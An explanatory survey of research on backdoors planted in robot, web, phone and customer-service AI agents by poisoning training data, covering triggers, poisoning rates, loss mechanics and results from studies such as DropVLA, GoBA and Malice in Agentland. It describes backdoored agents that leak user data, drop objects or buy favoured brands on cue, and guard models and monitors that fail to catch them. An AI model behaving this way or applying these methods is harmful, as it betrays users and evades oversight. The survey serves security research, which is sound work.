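# Backdoors planted in AI agents by poisoning text and image training data

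## What is a backdoor planted through training data?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and that appears only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger can be a word in an instruction, a coloured mark in the corner of an image, or an ordinary object on a table. Without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples or adds new ones, and someone else unknowingly trains the model on them.

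Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where they cause the model to assign a wrong label. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as moving a robot arm or tapping through a shopping site. A backdoor in an agent can cause a wrong action, such as making the robot arm drop what it is carrying or making the shopping assistant buy the brand the attacker prefers. A backdoor that produces an action or plan chosen by the attacker is called a decision-level backdoor. Nearly all the evidence about decision-level backdoors comes from controlled experiments on openly released models.

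### Learning by imitation

Most of the agents in those experiments learn by imitation. A person carries out a task, often by steering a robot remotely, while software records the instruction, the camera images and the movements. Each recording is called a demonstration, or episode. Training then adjusts a policy, a function that maps the agent's observations to its next action, to match the recorded actions as closely as possible. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. In *DropVLA*, a study of robot backdoors, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(a | v, x, s), the probability of action a given the camera image v, the instruction x and the robot's state s, which includes details such as its joint positions.

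Most early robot-backdoor studies attacked OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The paper that introduced it, *OpenVLA* (2024), describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot episodes. At each step, image encoders turn one camera picture into a sequence of numerical codes, which enter a language model alongside the words of the instruction. The model then outputs seven numbers: three for how far to move the robot's hand, three for how to rotate it, and one for whether to open or close the gripper. Because a language model produces tokens (words and pieces of words), the developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the model predicts movements the same way it predicts the next word. They also found that they had to run through the training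 data 27 times, where language models usually make one or two passes, so even a rare example has 27 chances to influence the model.

π0-fast and LIBERO also recur in the robot experiments. π0-fast is a vision-language-action model that takes several camera images, an instruction and the robot's own state as input, according to *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). It predicts a short run of future movements at once. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) compresses these movements with the same mathematical transform that JPEG uses for pictures, then turns them into tokens. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated benchmark of the same name, which has 130 manipulation tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 human demonstrations for each.

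Attack studies mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, which vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. LIBERO probably demands little real understanding of language. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. *Drop-Then-Recovery* reports that removing half the blocks of its language model raised its success on LIBERO from 95.0% to 98.3% after the same fine-tuning. LIBERO results that compare triggers in words with triggers in images therefore call for some caution.

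### What the experiments measure

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, which is M/(N + M) for N clean examples and M poisoned ones. The rate depends on the unit counted. Xu and colleagues count whole episodes. The share of time steps they altered is only about half as large, because the trigger enters partway through an episode.

The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. The intended behaviour varies between studies. Some attackers aim only to make the robot fail at its task, which can also happen without poisoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, put their trigger object in front of an unpoisoned OpenVLA and recorded failure in 56% of trials on LIBERO's long tasks. If any failure counted as a successful attack, the success rate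 there would be 56% without any poisoning. A far stricter measure counts only the trials in which the robot completes a different task chosen by the attacker.

Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does its ordinary work when no trigger is present. Some papers give the raw success rate. Xu and colleagues divide it by the success rate of an unpoisoned policy, so 99% in their results means the poisoned policy succeeded 99% as often as the unpoisoned one. The published averages that Huang and colleagues collect for unpoisoned models on LIBERO are a useful baseline for the raw rates: 76.5% for OpenVLA and between 94% and 97% for three newer models.

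### One loss, two behaviours

Write x for everything the policy observes and a for the recorded action, with a prime on both where the attacker has altered the example. Let ℓ measure how far the policy's output is from the recorded action. Training looks for parameters θ that make this total small:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(π(x; θ), a) + Σ ℓ(π(x′; θ), a′)

The left-hand sum is over the N clean examples and the right-hand sum is over the M poisoned ones. Only someone who knows which examples are poisoned can split them this way. The training code sums over all the examples together and treats every recorded action as correct, so nothing in the formula marks a′ as bad.

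Minimising the total teaches the model both behaviours because lowering one sum need not raise the other. Only poisoned inputs contain the trigger, so a single function can return the attacker's action for those and the proper action for clean inputs, and a model with billions of parameters can easily represent such a function. If the model has mastered the ordinary task but ignores the trigger, the right-hand sum is still high. Training makes small changes to θ that lower the total, and learning the trigger lowers it. Meanwhile, the clean examples preserve the ordinary behaviour, which also helps the attacker by hiding the backdoor from tests.

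*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot models, gives the loss as the sum of two averages, one to retain clean performance and one to inject the backdoor. Taken literally, that would give a handful of poisoned examples as much weight as the whole clean set. An attacker who can alter only the data cannot reweight the loss this way. In ordinary training every example counts once, as in the single sum over all episodes that Xu and colleagues write, so the average loss is (1 − α) times the clean average plus α times the poisoned average, where α is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the poisoned examples get 1% of the weight.

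### A toy case

A small share of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, each pairing an instruction with a recorded action, and ten of them contain a rare word and the attacker's action instead of the proper one. A model that ignores the word but gets everything else right will be wrong on those ten examples, or 1% of the data. It can remove these errors by learning to take the attacker's action whenever the word appears. Because the word appears nowhere else, learning this adds no errors on the other 990 examples.

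Now suppose that the same word also occurs in 90 of the clean examples, each with the proper action. Only 10 of the word's 100 appearances now support the link. A model that took the attacker's action whenever the word appeared would fix 10 errors but make 90 new ones, so its error would rise from 1% to 9%. If only the word sets the poisoned examples apart, the best a model can do is assign the attacker's action a probability of 10% when the word appears. A policy that always picks the most probable action will then never take the attacker's action.

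The loss leads to the same conclusion more precisely. A common choice of ℓ, and the one OpenVLA uses, is cross-entropy, which gives an example a loss of −ln p when the model assigned probability p to the recorded action. If the proper action is otherwise perfectly predictable, a model that ignores the word does best by giving the attacker's action a probability of 1% everywhere, for a total loss of about 56 over the 1,000 examples. If the word occurs only in poisoned examples, learning the exception reduces the loss to zero. If the word also occurs in 90 clean examples, learning the exception reduces the loss only to about 32.5. The same ten poisoned examples then allow a reduction of 23.5 instead of 56, and for most purposes that reduction does not help the attacker.

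This counting argument is about where the lowest loss lies. It does not guarantee that training gets there, and in robots it sometimes doesn't. Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for four robot models to make the robot abandon its instruction and carry out a whole pick-and-place task chosen by the attacker. With ordinary mixed training, the better of the two earlier attacks they tried succeeded in 15.5% of trials on average. In the updates to OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO suite, the clean and poisoned examples pushed the parameters in conflicting directions 68% of the time. Their own method raised the average success rate to 78.2%, but it tuned the trigger against the model and steered the clean and poisoned examples into separate sets of parameters. Both steps require access to the model or its training.

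So the two sums can interfere with each other during training even when a solution exists that satisfies both. The amount of interference probably depends on how much the attacker wants the agent to do. Xu and colleagues needed to poison well under 1% of episodes to make a simulated gripper open on cue, but a full task is a long chain of movements that must all be right.

### From image labels to agents

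The idea goes back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worried about companies that hand the training of their image classifiers to an outside contractor. They first imagined two networks side by side, one doing the ordinary job and one looking only for the trigger, with a switch that selects the attacker's output when the trigger appears. A contractor cannot add a second network to a design that the customer specified, so they asked whether a single ordinary network could do both jobs through its weights alone.

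Gu and colleagues showed that a single network can classify clean images accurately and still give the attacker's label when a trigger appears. They used one bright pixel in the corner of handwritten digits as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the triggered ones. In a variant where the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, they found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. They also trained a street-sign detector that labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the signs bore a small sticker. Some of the effect survived retraining on Swedish signs, where accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. Testing these networks on held-out clean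 images would not have revealed the backdoors.

*BadNets* is weaker evidence of what poisoned data can do alone, because the attacker also ran the training. For some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the network would fit the poisoned examples at all.

Agents built on language models add new places to hide a trigger. Such an agent repeatedly writes down a thought, takes an action and reads the observation that comes back. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of backdoor attack on these agents, mainly using a shopping agent. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request, so when a customer asks for sneakers, the agent searches for only one brand. In an observation attack, the trigger is in what the agent reads as it works. The agent searches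 normally but buys the favoured brand whenever it appears in the results. A thought attack changes only the intermediate steps. An agent asked for a translation delivers a correct one but always uses a tool that the attacker chose, so checking the final answer would not reveal the attack.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a mixture of agent tasks that included about 350 shopping examples. The query attack succeeded 51% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% with 40. The observation attack was harder to plant, succeeding 48% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 78% with 50. Some of those successes were chance, because unpoisoned agents bought the favoured brand in 7% to 9% of the same tests. One possible reason the observation attack was harder to plant is the dilution seen in the toy case, since a brand name can also appear in ordinary search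 results where the recorded agent bought something else.

The backdoored agents still completed their purchases, but the products matched the requests less closely. In the query attack with 50 poisoned examples, the backdoored agent scored 48 on this match, compared with 65 for the ordinary agent. An agent trained on 50 extra harmless examples scored 62, so the additional data by itself explains little of the drop.

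Yang and colleagues report two poisoning rates, one relative to all the training data and one relative to the task under attack. In the thought attack, the second rate is the share of translation examples that use the attacker's tool, and an attacker who supplies those examples can make it 100%. This matters because ordinary users can set off these backdoors. Any customer who wants sneakers will type the word, whereas somebody has to put a sticker on a stop sign. For ordinary users to set off the backdoor, the trigger must be common in use but, in the training data, either rare or almost always paired with the attacker's action.

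## What can an attacker do with access only to the data?

A data-only attacker supplies or alters some of the examples on which someone else trains an agent, and controls nothing else. In a robot demonstration, the attacker can change the camera images, the instruction or the recorded movements. Xu and colleagues assumed such an attacker in their DropVLA experiments, one who cannot see or change the model's parameters, its gradients (the directions in which training should move the parameters), the training code or the optimiser settings.

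An attacker with access only to the data has to guess how the victim will train the model. The robot model in DropVLA predicts several movements at once and learns from short, overlapping segments of each episode. Changing the recorded action only at isolated moments could have given the model contradictory examples, so Xu and colleagues changed it over a continuous stretch, matching the length of the run of movements the model predicts. A real attacker might not know that length. Xu and colleagues also turned off image augmentation, the random cropping and similar changes that developers often apply to training pictures. An attacker who only contributed data could not have done this, and cropping might have removed a trigger near the edge of the image. The set-up therefore probably made the attack somewhat easier than it would be under the stated threat model.

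Other knowledge is easier to get. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their attacker "gray-box" because the attacker knows what the agent's observations look like and which commands the agent's software accepts. An attacker without that knowledge might write poisoned examples that teach commands the software rejects. Standard agent frameworks publish these details.

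The attacker also needs the trigger to appear once the agent is in use. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a screen-operating agent click wherever a small patch of visual noise appears. They suggest that an attacker could place such patches in product pictures, profile pictures or video thumbnails.

### Stronger access and run-time attacks

An attacker who controls training can also choose the loss, the training steps or the weights, but then has to get somebody to use the finished model. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who fine-tunes a model for household robots, publishes it as an ordinary improved version and waits for people to download it. An attacker can also edit the weights without any training. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes planting backdoors in robot models only by flipping bits, the ones and zeros that store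 a model.

Run-time attacks do not change the model's weights. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads as it works, such as a web page. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants a false entry among the notes or documents that the agent looks up. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks on agents' planning, memory and tools. One memory attack produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in 59% to 92% of a coding agent's trials, depending on which of five commercial models the agent used.

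The planted material often kept influencing later steps. With a GPT-based agent, Feng and colleagues saw the trigger persist in 78% of memory attacks, 60% of tool attacks and 44% of planning attacks. Still, deleting a false memory should stop it from influencing new tasks, whereas a backdoor learned in training stays in the weights and in every copy of the model.

### Ways into the training data

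Anyone who controls a web page that a crawler visits can supply training examples to whoever uses the crawl. Boisvert and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Agents usually get their final training from much smaller collections, where one contributor can supply a larger share of the data. The LIBERO suite that Xu and colleagues used has 432 demonstrations, so someone who contributed five to a shared collection of that size would control more than 1% of it.

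Shared data sets are an obvious way to attack robots, since hobbyists and laboratories exchange demonstrations. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes an attack that poisons a few episodes in a data set used to fine-tune smolVLA, an open robot model, to move Lego bricks. When the instruction contains a trigger word, the arm moves to one fixed position instead of doing its task. Ye and colleagues say that a developer might accidentally use a compromised public data set, or that an insider might tamper with the company's own data.

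An attacker could also poison user logs. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* that developers often fine-tune phone agents on small amounts of user data, so an attacker could add poisoned examples through feedback or crowdsourcing.

Agent developers have also begun to collect training data without people. They record a strong "teacher" model browsing websites or using tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings, or traces. An attacker who controls a page or tool that the teacher visits can influence the traces without directly accessing the data set.

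### Poisoning web and customer-service agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested this last route alongside two more familiar ones, poisoned training data and a poisoned base model. Their main backdoor makes the agent send private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server. They ran the tests on τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to help simulated retail or airline customers, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. Most of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

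For direct data poisoning, the customer-service agent learned from 4,000 successful traces plus the poisoned ones. The attack had no effect with 40 poisoned traces and succeeded 1% of the time with 80, but it succeeded 97% of the time with 100, which is 2.5% of the number of successful traces. The web agent's training set had 45,000 examples. The smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225 (0.5%), and with 454 (1%) the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

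The choice of trigger and action made a large difference. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger that resembled ordinary accessibility text worked in 98% of web tests, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8%. Boisvert and colleagues also trained the web agent to visit a website of the attacker's choosing. This attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would notice. Leaking data is easier to hide because the agent can continue its task afterwards. Larger models were no safer. With 5% poisoning on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded in 47% of tests with the 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

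In the base-model scenario, the attacker trains and releases a backdoored model, which requires far more than access to the data. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models with poisoning rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena, then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena, even though the clean web data came from the same collection as the poisoned data.

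To poison the environment, the researchers placed instructions in a tool's output or in web pages that the teacher visited. The teacher followed them often enough to put 200 poisoned traces into the customer-service data (5%) and 1,242 poisoned examples into the web data (2.3%). The web examples had already passed two rounds of automated labelling and quality checks. After training, the students leaked data in 100% of customer-service tests and 92% of web tests.

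The test used the same injected instructions as the trigger, so ordinary prompt injection could explain some of the leaks. Boisvert and colleagues gave the instructions to students that had not trained on the poisoned traces, and these leaked data in 17% and 41% of tests. Training on the poisoned traces therefore made the students much more likely to follow that particular injection. But the attacker still had to tell the agent what to do at run time, so the experiment does not show whether a harmless-looking signal alone would work after environment poisoning.

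The safeguards did poorly. Boisvert and colleagues first screened the training data with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. The guard model that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service data, because the benchmark's simulated conversations routinely contain addresses and card details.

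One guard model, AprielGuard, did better on the web data from the poisoned environment, catching 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. More than 370 poisoned examples would have remained, which Boisvert and colleagues consider enough for an attack. That is plausible but not certain. In their direct-poisoning test, which used a different trigger, attacks with 225 poisoned examples barely worked, while attacks with 454 worked almost every time.

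Guards that watched the agent at run time barely helped either. In web tests of environment poisoning, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with one guard and 93% with another, compared with 92% with none. On the poisoned base models, a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

This leak works only if the agent can send data out, an ability the researchers added to their web agent. They suggest that an attacker could instead aim for other actions, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

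### What each attack requires

Some attacks don't interfere with the victim's training but still need a model to prepare the poison. In VIBMA, a phone attack, Wang and colleagues make tiny changes to screenshots without changing the text or recorded actions. The changes are calculated so that training on the altered screenshots moves the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training it to take the attacker's action when it sees a screenshot with the trigger. This calculation requires gradients, and they assume that the attacker has the same pre-trained model that the victim will fine-tune. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the robot's starting position. The attacker probably has to test candidate positions on a stand-in model to find a good one.

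*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues) describes a "black-box" attack that adds small deviations to a robot's movements. These deviations build up while the robot carries out several movements without looking again. The attack appears to require access only to the data.

Other attacks need control of training. In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker first trains the vision part of a robot model to represent pictures with the trigger very differently from ordinary ones, then trains the rest of the model on clean data. In the AgentGhost attack from *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a dishonest provider trains a phone agent with an extra loss term that separates examples by trigger. *AgentRAE* (2026) uses app icons in notifications as triggers and first trains the agent to be more sensitive to small differences between icons. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss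 term that compares the robot's movements with and without the trigger.

| The attacker must control | Attack | Agent | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training data | Xu and colleagues, DropVLA | Robot | Training settings favoured the attacker |
| Some training data | Li and colleagues, BackdoorVLA | Robot | Ordinary training on the poisoned data |
| Some training data | *!Imperio, smolVLA* | Robot | Trigger word in the instruction |
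| Some training data | Boisvert and colleagues, direct poisoning | Web and customer service | Must know the accepted commands |
| Some training data | Ye and colleagues, VisualTrap | Screen | One scenario has the victim download a poisoned model; some tests froze parts of the model |
| Probably only some training data | Xu and colleagues, SilentDrift | Robot | Described as black-box |
| Pages or tools that the teacher uses | Boisvert and colleagues, environment poisoning | Web and customer service | Trigger contains the instructions |
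| Some training data and probably a stand-in model | *State Backdoor* | Robot | Trigger is the starting position |
| Some training images and a copy of the pre-trained model | Wang and colleagues, VIBMA | Phone | No control of the victim's training |
| Training | *BadVLA* | Robot | Changes the loss and the training stages |
| Training | Huang and colleagues | Robot | Also tunes the trigger against the model |
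| Training | Liu and colleagues, TrapVLA | Robot | Adds a loss term |
| Training | Zhan and colleagues, BEAT | Household robot (simulated) | Adds a second training stage |
| Training | Cheng and colleagues, AgentGhost | Phone | Adds a loss term |
| Training | *AgentRAE* | Phone | Two training stages |
| Training | Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned base model | Web and customer service | Victim later fine-tunes on clean data |
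| Stored weights | *FlipVLA* | Robot | Bit flips only |
| A running agent's plans, memory or tools | Feng and colleagues, attacks compared in BackdoorAgent | Several | Required access varies by attack |

### Why "black-box" is a poor guide

Researchers use "black-box" for quite different situations. Xu and colleagues, in *DropVLA*, use it for an attacker who can change some data but cannot see the model or its training. Cheng and colleagues use it for attackers who change what appears on the screen of an agent already in use. *BadVLA* assumes an attacker with full access to the model, but claims control "even under black-box deployment".

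The label "data poisoning" is no more reliable. Li and colleagues apply it to all the earlier robot backdoors they cover, including BadVLA, and a survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), also lists BadVLA among attacks that inject poisoned samples. *State Backdoor* makes the opposite mistake. It states that existing robot backdoors need access to the training pipeline, although Xu and colleagues had described a data-only attack in 2025.

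These differences matter when comparing poisoning rates. The rate limits someone who contributes a few demonstrations to a shared data set much more than someone who runs the training and can add as many poisoned examples as they like. For BadVLA, the rate is hardly meaningful because the training never pairs the trigger with a chosen action. A low rate achieved with control of training is therefore weak evidence of what a contributor could do with the same number of examples.

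The best evidence on how much an attacker gains by controlling training comes from papers that also test ordinary training on poisoned data. Liu and colleagues score each TrapVLA model out of 100 by averaging how much clean performance it keeps and how often it fails in the way the attacker intended. On OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary training with text triggers averaged 69 across the four LIBERO suites, and adding their loss term, which requires control over training, raised this to 97. On π0.5, another open robot model, the loss term raised the average only from 93 to 94. Liu and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may learn both normal and triggered behaviour more easily because it has a separate component for generating movements.

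For phone and household agents, controlling the training mainly seems to make the backdoor harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues tried two older attacks on a phone agent with ordinary training. Both could produce the attacker's action, but the agent's accuracy on clean steps fell from 76% to about 60%, compared with a reported loss of only about 1% with AgentGhost. Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could make a household agent switch to the attacker's plan on up to 80% of inputs without the trigger, so they added a second stage.

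In *BadVLA*, a robot trained on conventionally poisoned data failed every task, with or without the trigger, and the paper argues that conventional data poisoning does not work on this kind of model. But that test paired the trigger with random movements. DropVLA and BackdoorVLA used consistent movements and planted working backdoors with ordinary training, so the failure probably reflects the setup of BadVLA's test more than a general limit of data poisoning.

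## How do poisoned demonstrations change what a robot does?

An attacker who rewrites the movements in a robot demonstration can change a single action, for example by making the gripper open too early. The attacker can also replace the whole trajectory (the path of movements from the start of a task to its end) or substitute a different goal, such as moving a particular box to a particular spot.

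A model that learns by imitation is trained only on trajectories, so whether an attack targets a trajectory or a goal depends mostly on how researchers score it. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the robot reproduces a predefined sequence of movements. Under a goal-based score, any path that leaves the right object in the right place counts as a success.

### Opening the gripper on cue

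Xu and colleagues designed DropVLA to target a single action, opening the gripper. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step, one of which opens or closes the gripper. In the poisoned episodes, the attack changes the gripper command from closed to open once the trigger has appeared and leaves the other six numbers unchanged. A robot that learns this will drop whatever it is carrying when the trigger comes into view.

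The attack was also designed to control when the robot lets go. In the simulated tests, software tracked the height of the object the robot was handling. Once the robot lifted it past a set height, called the "decision point", a small mark appeared in the camera image and stayed until the object fell back below that height. An attack counted as successful only if the robot carried out the opening command within 0.05 seconds of the mark's appearance, which is 25 steps of a control loop that runs 500 times a second. In successful trials, the robot took 7 to 9 milliseconds on average to do this. These are simulated times, so they leave out the time a real computer would need to run the model.

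Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even a clumsy robot would rarely drop something within 0.05 seconds of a mark appearing. When Xu and colleagues removed the mark, the success rate of the image-trigger attack fell to zero.

Xu and colleagues changed the gripper command over a continuous stretch because the training segments overlap. Each segment is eight movements long, so the command at any one moment appears in up to eight segments. If an attacker changed the command at only one moment, the segment starting there would contain one "open" command followed by seven "closed" commands. The segment starting one step later would begin from an almost identical picture, with the mark still in view, but would contain only "closed" commands.

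Contradictory labels like these can cancel the attack completely. Xu and colleagues trained with an absolute-error loss, which is the distance between the predicted command and the recorded one. Write closed as +1 and open as −1, and suppose that a share q of nearly identical examples has the label "open". A prediction g between the two then has an average error of

q(g + 1) + (1 − q)(1 − g) = 1 − (1 − 2q)g

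If q is below one half, the error is lowest at g = +1, which is fully closed, so the minority labels do not open the gripper even partly. Changing the command over a continuous stretch raises q well above one half for the movements just after the mark appears, and the best prediction becomes fully open.

When the only trigger was a mark in the image, the attack succeeded in 98.67% of trials with 0.31% of the episodes poisoned, or one or two out of 432. This success rate is an average over three training runs, each with 200 test trials. Without the trigger, the poisoned models kept 99.17% of an unpoisoned model's performance. Poisoning 5% of the episodes raised the success rate only to 99.67%. Triggers in the instruction were far less reliable at the lowest poisoning rate.

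Even one or two poisoned episodes contain many altered time steps. At the lowest rate, Xu and colleagues changed roughly 80 of the 52,970 recorded time steps. The model already learns to open the gripper when it puts an object down, so the poison only has to teach it to open the gripper in one more situation. The mark, like the rare word in the toy case, appears nowhere in the clean data.

### The same mark in a different place

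Moving the mark reduced the attack's success more than changing its appearance did. Xu and colleagues changed the mark's shape, doubled its size and made it mostly transparent, and each time the attack succeeded in 99.5% of trials. When they moved the mark from its usual place to the bottom-right corner, success fell to 85.5%. When they put it in the centre of the image, success fell to 0.5%, or one trial in 200.

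Yet the same kind of backdoor carried over well to tasks that the model had not trained on. Xu and colleagues trained the model on the LIBERO suite that varies the spatial layout and tested it on the one that varies the goal. The robot reached the decision point in 134 of 200 trials, and the attack succeeded in 96.27% of those. Excluding the other 66 is reasonable for measuring whether the backdoor transfers, since the trigger had no chance to work in them. But an attacker would have seen the robot drop the object in about 129 of all 200 trials, or 65%.

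These results would make sense if the model learned to respond to the mark only in one part of the picture. The transfer test changed the task but presumably left the mark where it had been in training. Every poisoned example showed the mark in the same place, so training never rewarded the model for recognising it elsewhere. Turning off image augmentation may have made the model more dependent on the mark's position. Random cropping would have shifted the mark slightly between training passes, and the model might have learned to tolerate some movement.

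The position of a real object on a table matters a great deal, because the object appears at different pixels if the camera or the robot moves. Position hardly matters for a mark inserted into the camera feed, since the attacker can always put it in the right place.

### Replaying a whole trajectory

Li and colleagues tried a more ambitious attack, BackdoorVLA, as part of their AttackVLA benchmark. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by adding an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, then replacing all the recorded movements with a different complete sequence. In simulation, they picked this sequence at random from the same benchmark data. They attacked OpenVLA, π0-fast and SpatialVLA, an open robot model that also takes in 3D spatial information.

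The attack succeeded in 58.4% of trials on average, with large differences between models and suites.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100.0% | 87.8% | 56.7% | 81.5% |
| Spatial layout | 90.0% | 53.3% | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| Goals | 92.2% | 44.4% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
| Long tasks | 19.2% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 28.1% |
| Average | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 58.4% |

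The π0-fast column is less certain than the others because Li and colleagues report two averages for it at the same 4% poisoning rate, 48.23% in their main results and 43.20% in a comparison of poisoning rates. The two sets of results differ on the object suite (56.7% and 43.3%) and the goal suite (10.0% and 3.3%). The overall average of 58.4% uses the higher figure and would be 56.7% with the lower one.

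The attack did worst on the long tasks, where it succeeded in 28.07% of trials. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tasks and the small number of demonstrations, so the poisoned examples did not cover every case. Errors also compound over a long sequence. If a task had ten stages and the robot completed each one 90% of the time, it would finish the whole task in only about 35% of its attempts.

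Some of the failures occur because the model is poor at long tasks in general, not because of the backdoor. The poisoned SpatialVLA completed 21% of the attacker's long tasks, about the same as the 19% it completed of its ordinary ones. OpenVLA, however, completed 77% of its ordinary long tasks and only 19% of the attacker's, so it had learned the attacker's sequences much less well.

### Substituting a goal

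*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses an everyday object as the trigger and leaves the instruction unchanged. The attack, GoBA, is meant to make the robot ignore its instruction whenever a certain box is in the scene, and instead pick up the box and put it down on the right-hand side of the work surface. People recorded the poisoned demonstrations by steering the simulated robot. The attacker only needs to be able to add such recordings to the training data, though the main tests used a fairly high poisoning rate of 10%.

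Zhou and colleagues scored each trial at one of three levels. At the lowest level, the robot touches nothing. At the middle, it reaches for the attacker's object but fails to pick it up or put it in the right place. At the highest, it completes the attacker's goal.

With π0, a relative of π0-fast that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens, the robot completed the attacker's goal in 97.0% of trials on average. With OpenVLA, it did so in 58.4%, which is coincidentally the same as BackdoorVLA's average. Neither model performed meaningfully worse on clean inputs.

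OpenVLA scored lower mostly because it went for the box but failed to finish the job, which happened in about 37% of trials. It touched nothing in only 2% to 3%. It failed its original task in 99% of trials, so the box nearly always diverted it from the instruction. OpenVLA is also weaker in general. Its poisoned version completed about 80% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 95% for π0.

GoBA worked well on the long suite, where BackdoorVLA had trouble. π0 completed the attacker's goal in 97.9% of trials there, but its ordinary tasks in only 87.3%. GoBA most likely did better because its goal is always one short pick-and-place task, even when the user asks for something long. BackdoorVLA took its targets from the benchmark data, so its attacks on the long suite were probably long too. GoBA's higher poisoning rate may also have helped. The 97.9% is therefore not evidence that an attacker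 can reliably make a robot carry out a long sequence.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the attack on OpenVLA, using a packet of cookies as the trigger. Changing the colour of the packaging raised the success rate from 62% to as much as 77%. Size mattered little, and the rate stayed between 48% and 55% for packets ranging from a thousandth of the original volume to more than three times that volume. But each model responded almost only to the size it had trained on, so an attacker would need a packet of that size.

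Ease of grasping mattered much more. With a knife as the trigger, the robot completed the goal in only 26% of trials and tried but failed in 59%. In GoBA the robot has to pick up the trigger itself, so an object that is hard to grasp makes the attack less likely to succeed even if the model recognises it perfectly. In BackdoorVLA the robot doesn't have to move the trigger object. When Li and colleagues tried a cup, a wine bottle and a popcorn container as triggers on OpenVLA, the success rate on the object suite was at least 98.9% with each.

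The attack's success also depended on the recorded movements. It succeeded in 62% of trials when the attacker taught OpenVLA to pick up the cookies and put them in a new place. When the attacker's recordings had the robot pick up the correct object and put it in the wrong place, success fell to 49%, and the arm touched nothing in 30% of trials. One possible reason is that these recordings match the clean ones until the robot has picked up the object, so the model gets less training in acting differently when the trigger is in view.

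### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

Huang and colleagues tested two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, at a poisoning rate of 1%. The robots completed the attacker's task in an average of 8% to 18% of trials, depending on the model, but failed their original tasks in 70% to 94%. On OpenVLA-OFT in the goal suite, GoBA made the original task fail in 94.2% of trials and achieved the attacker's goal in 35.6%. Counting only failures of the original task would therefore greatly overstate how often the attacker succeeded in controlling the robot.

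To see where attempts failed, Huang and colleagues also divided the attacker's task into approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stably in place. The robots nearly always approached the object under every attack, so the model had evidently learned to detect it. On OpenVLA-OFT in the spatial suite, the share of trials still succeeding fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing under GoBA, and by 45.0 points between releasing and stable placement under BackdoorVLA.

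Strict scoring explains some of that last drop. The object had to lie still near the centre of the plate for 12 consecutive steps, so a robot that put it down slightly off-centre would fail even after doing nearly everything the attacker wanted. GoBA's losses are harder to explain this way, because many of its robots lifted the object but never released it.

DropVLA's attack ends after one command, but a model carrying out a substituted task has to keep following the attacker's goal while every new camera image also shows the objects named in the user's instruction. Nearly all of its training examples pair an instruction with actions that follow it.

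### Drift within a run of movements

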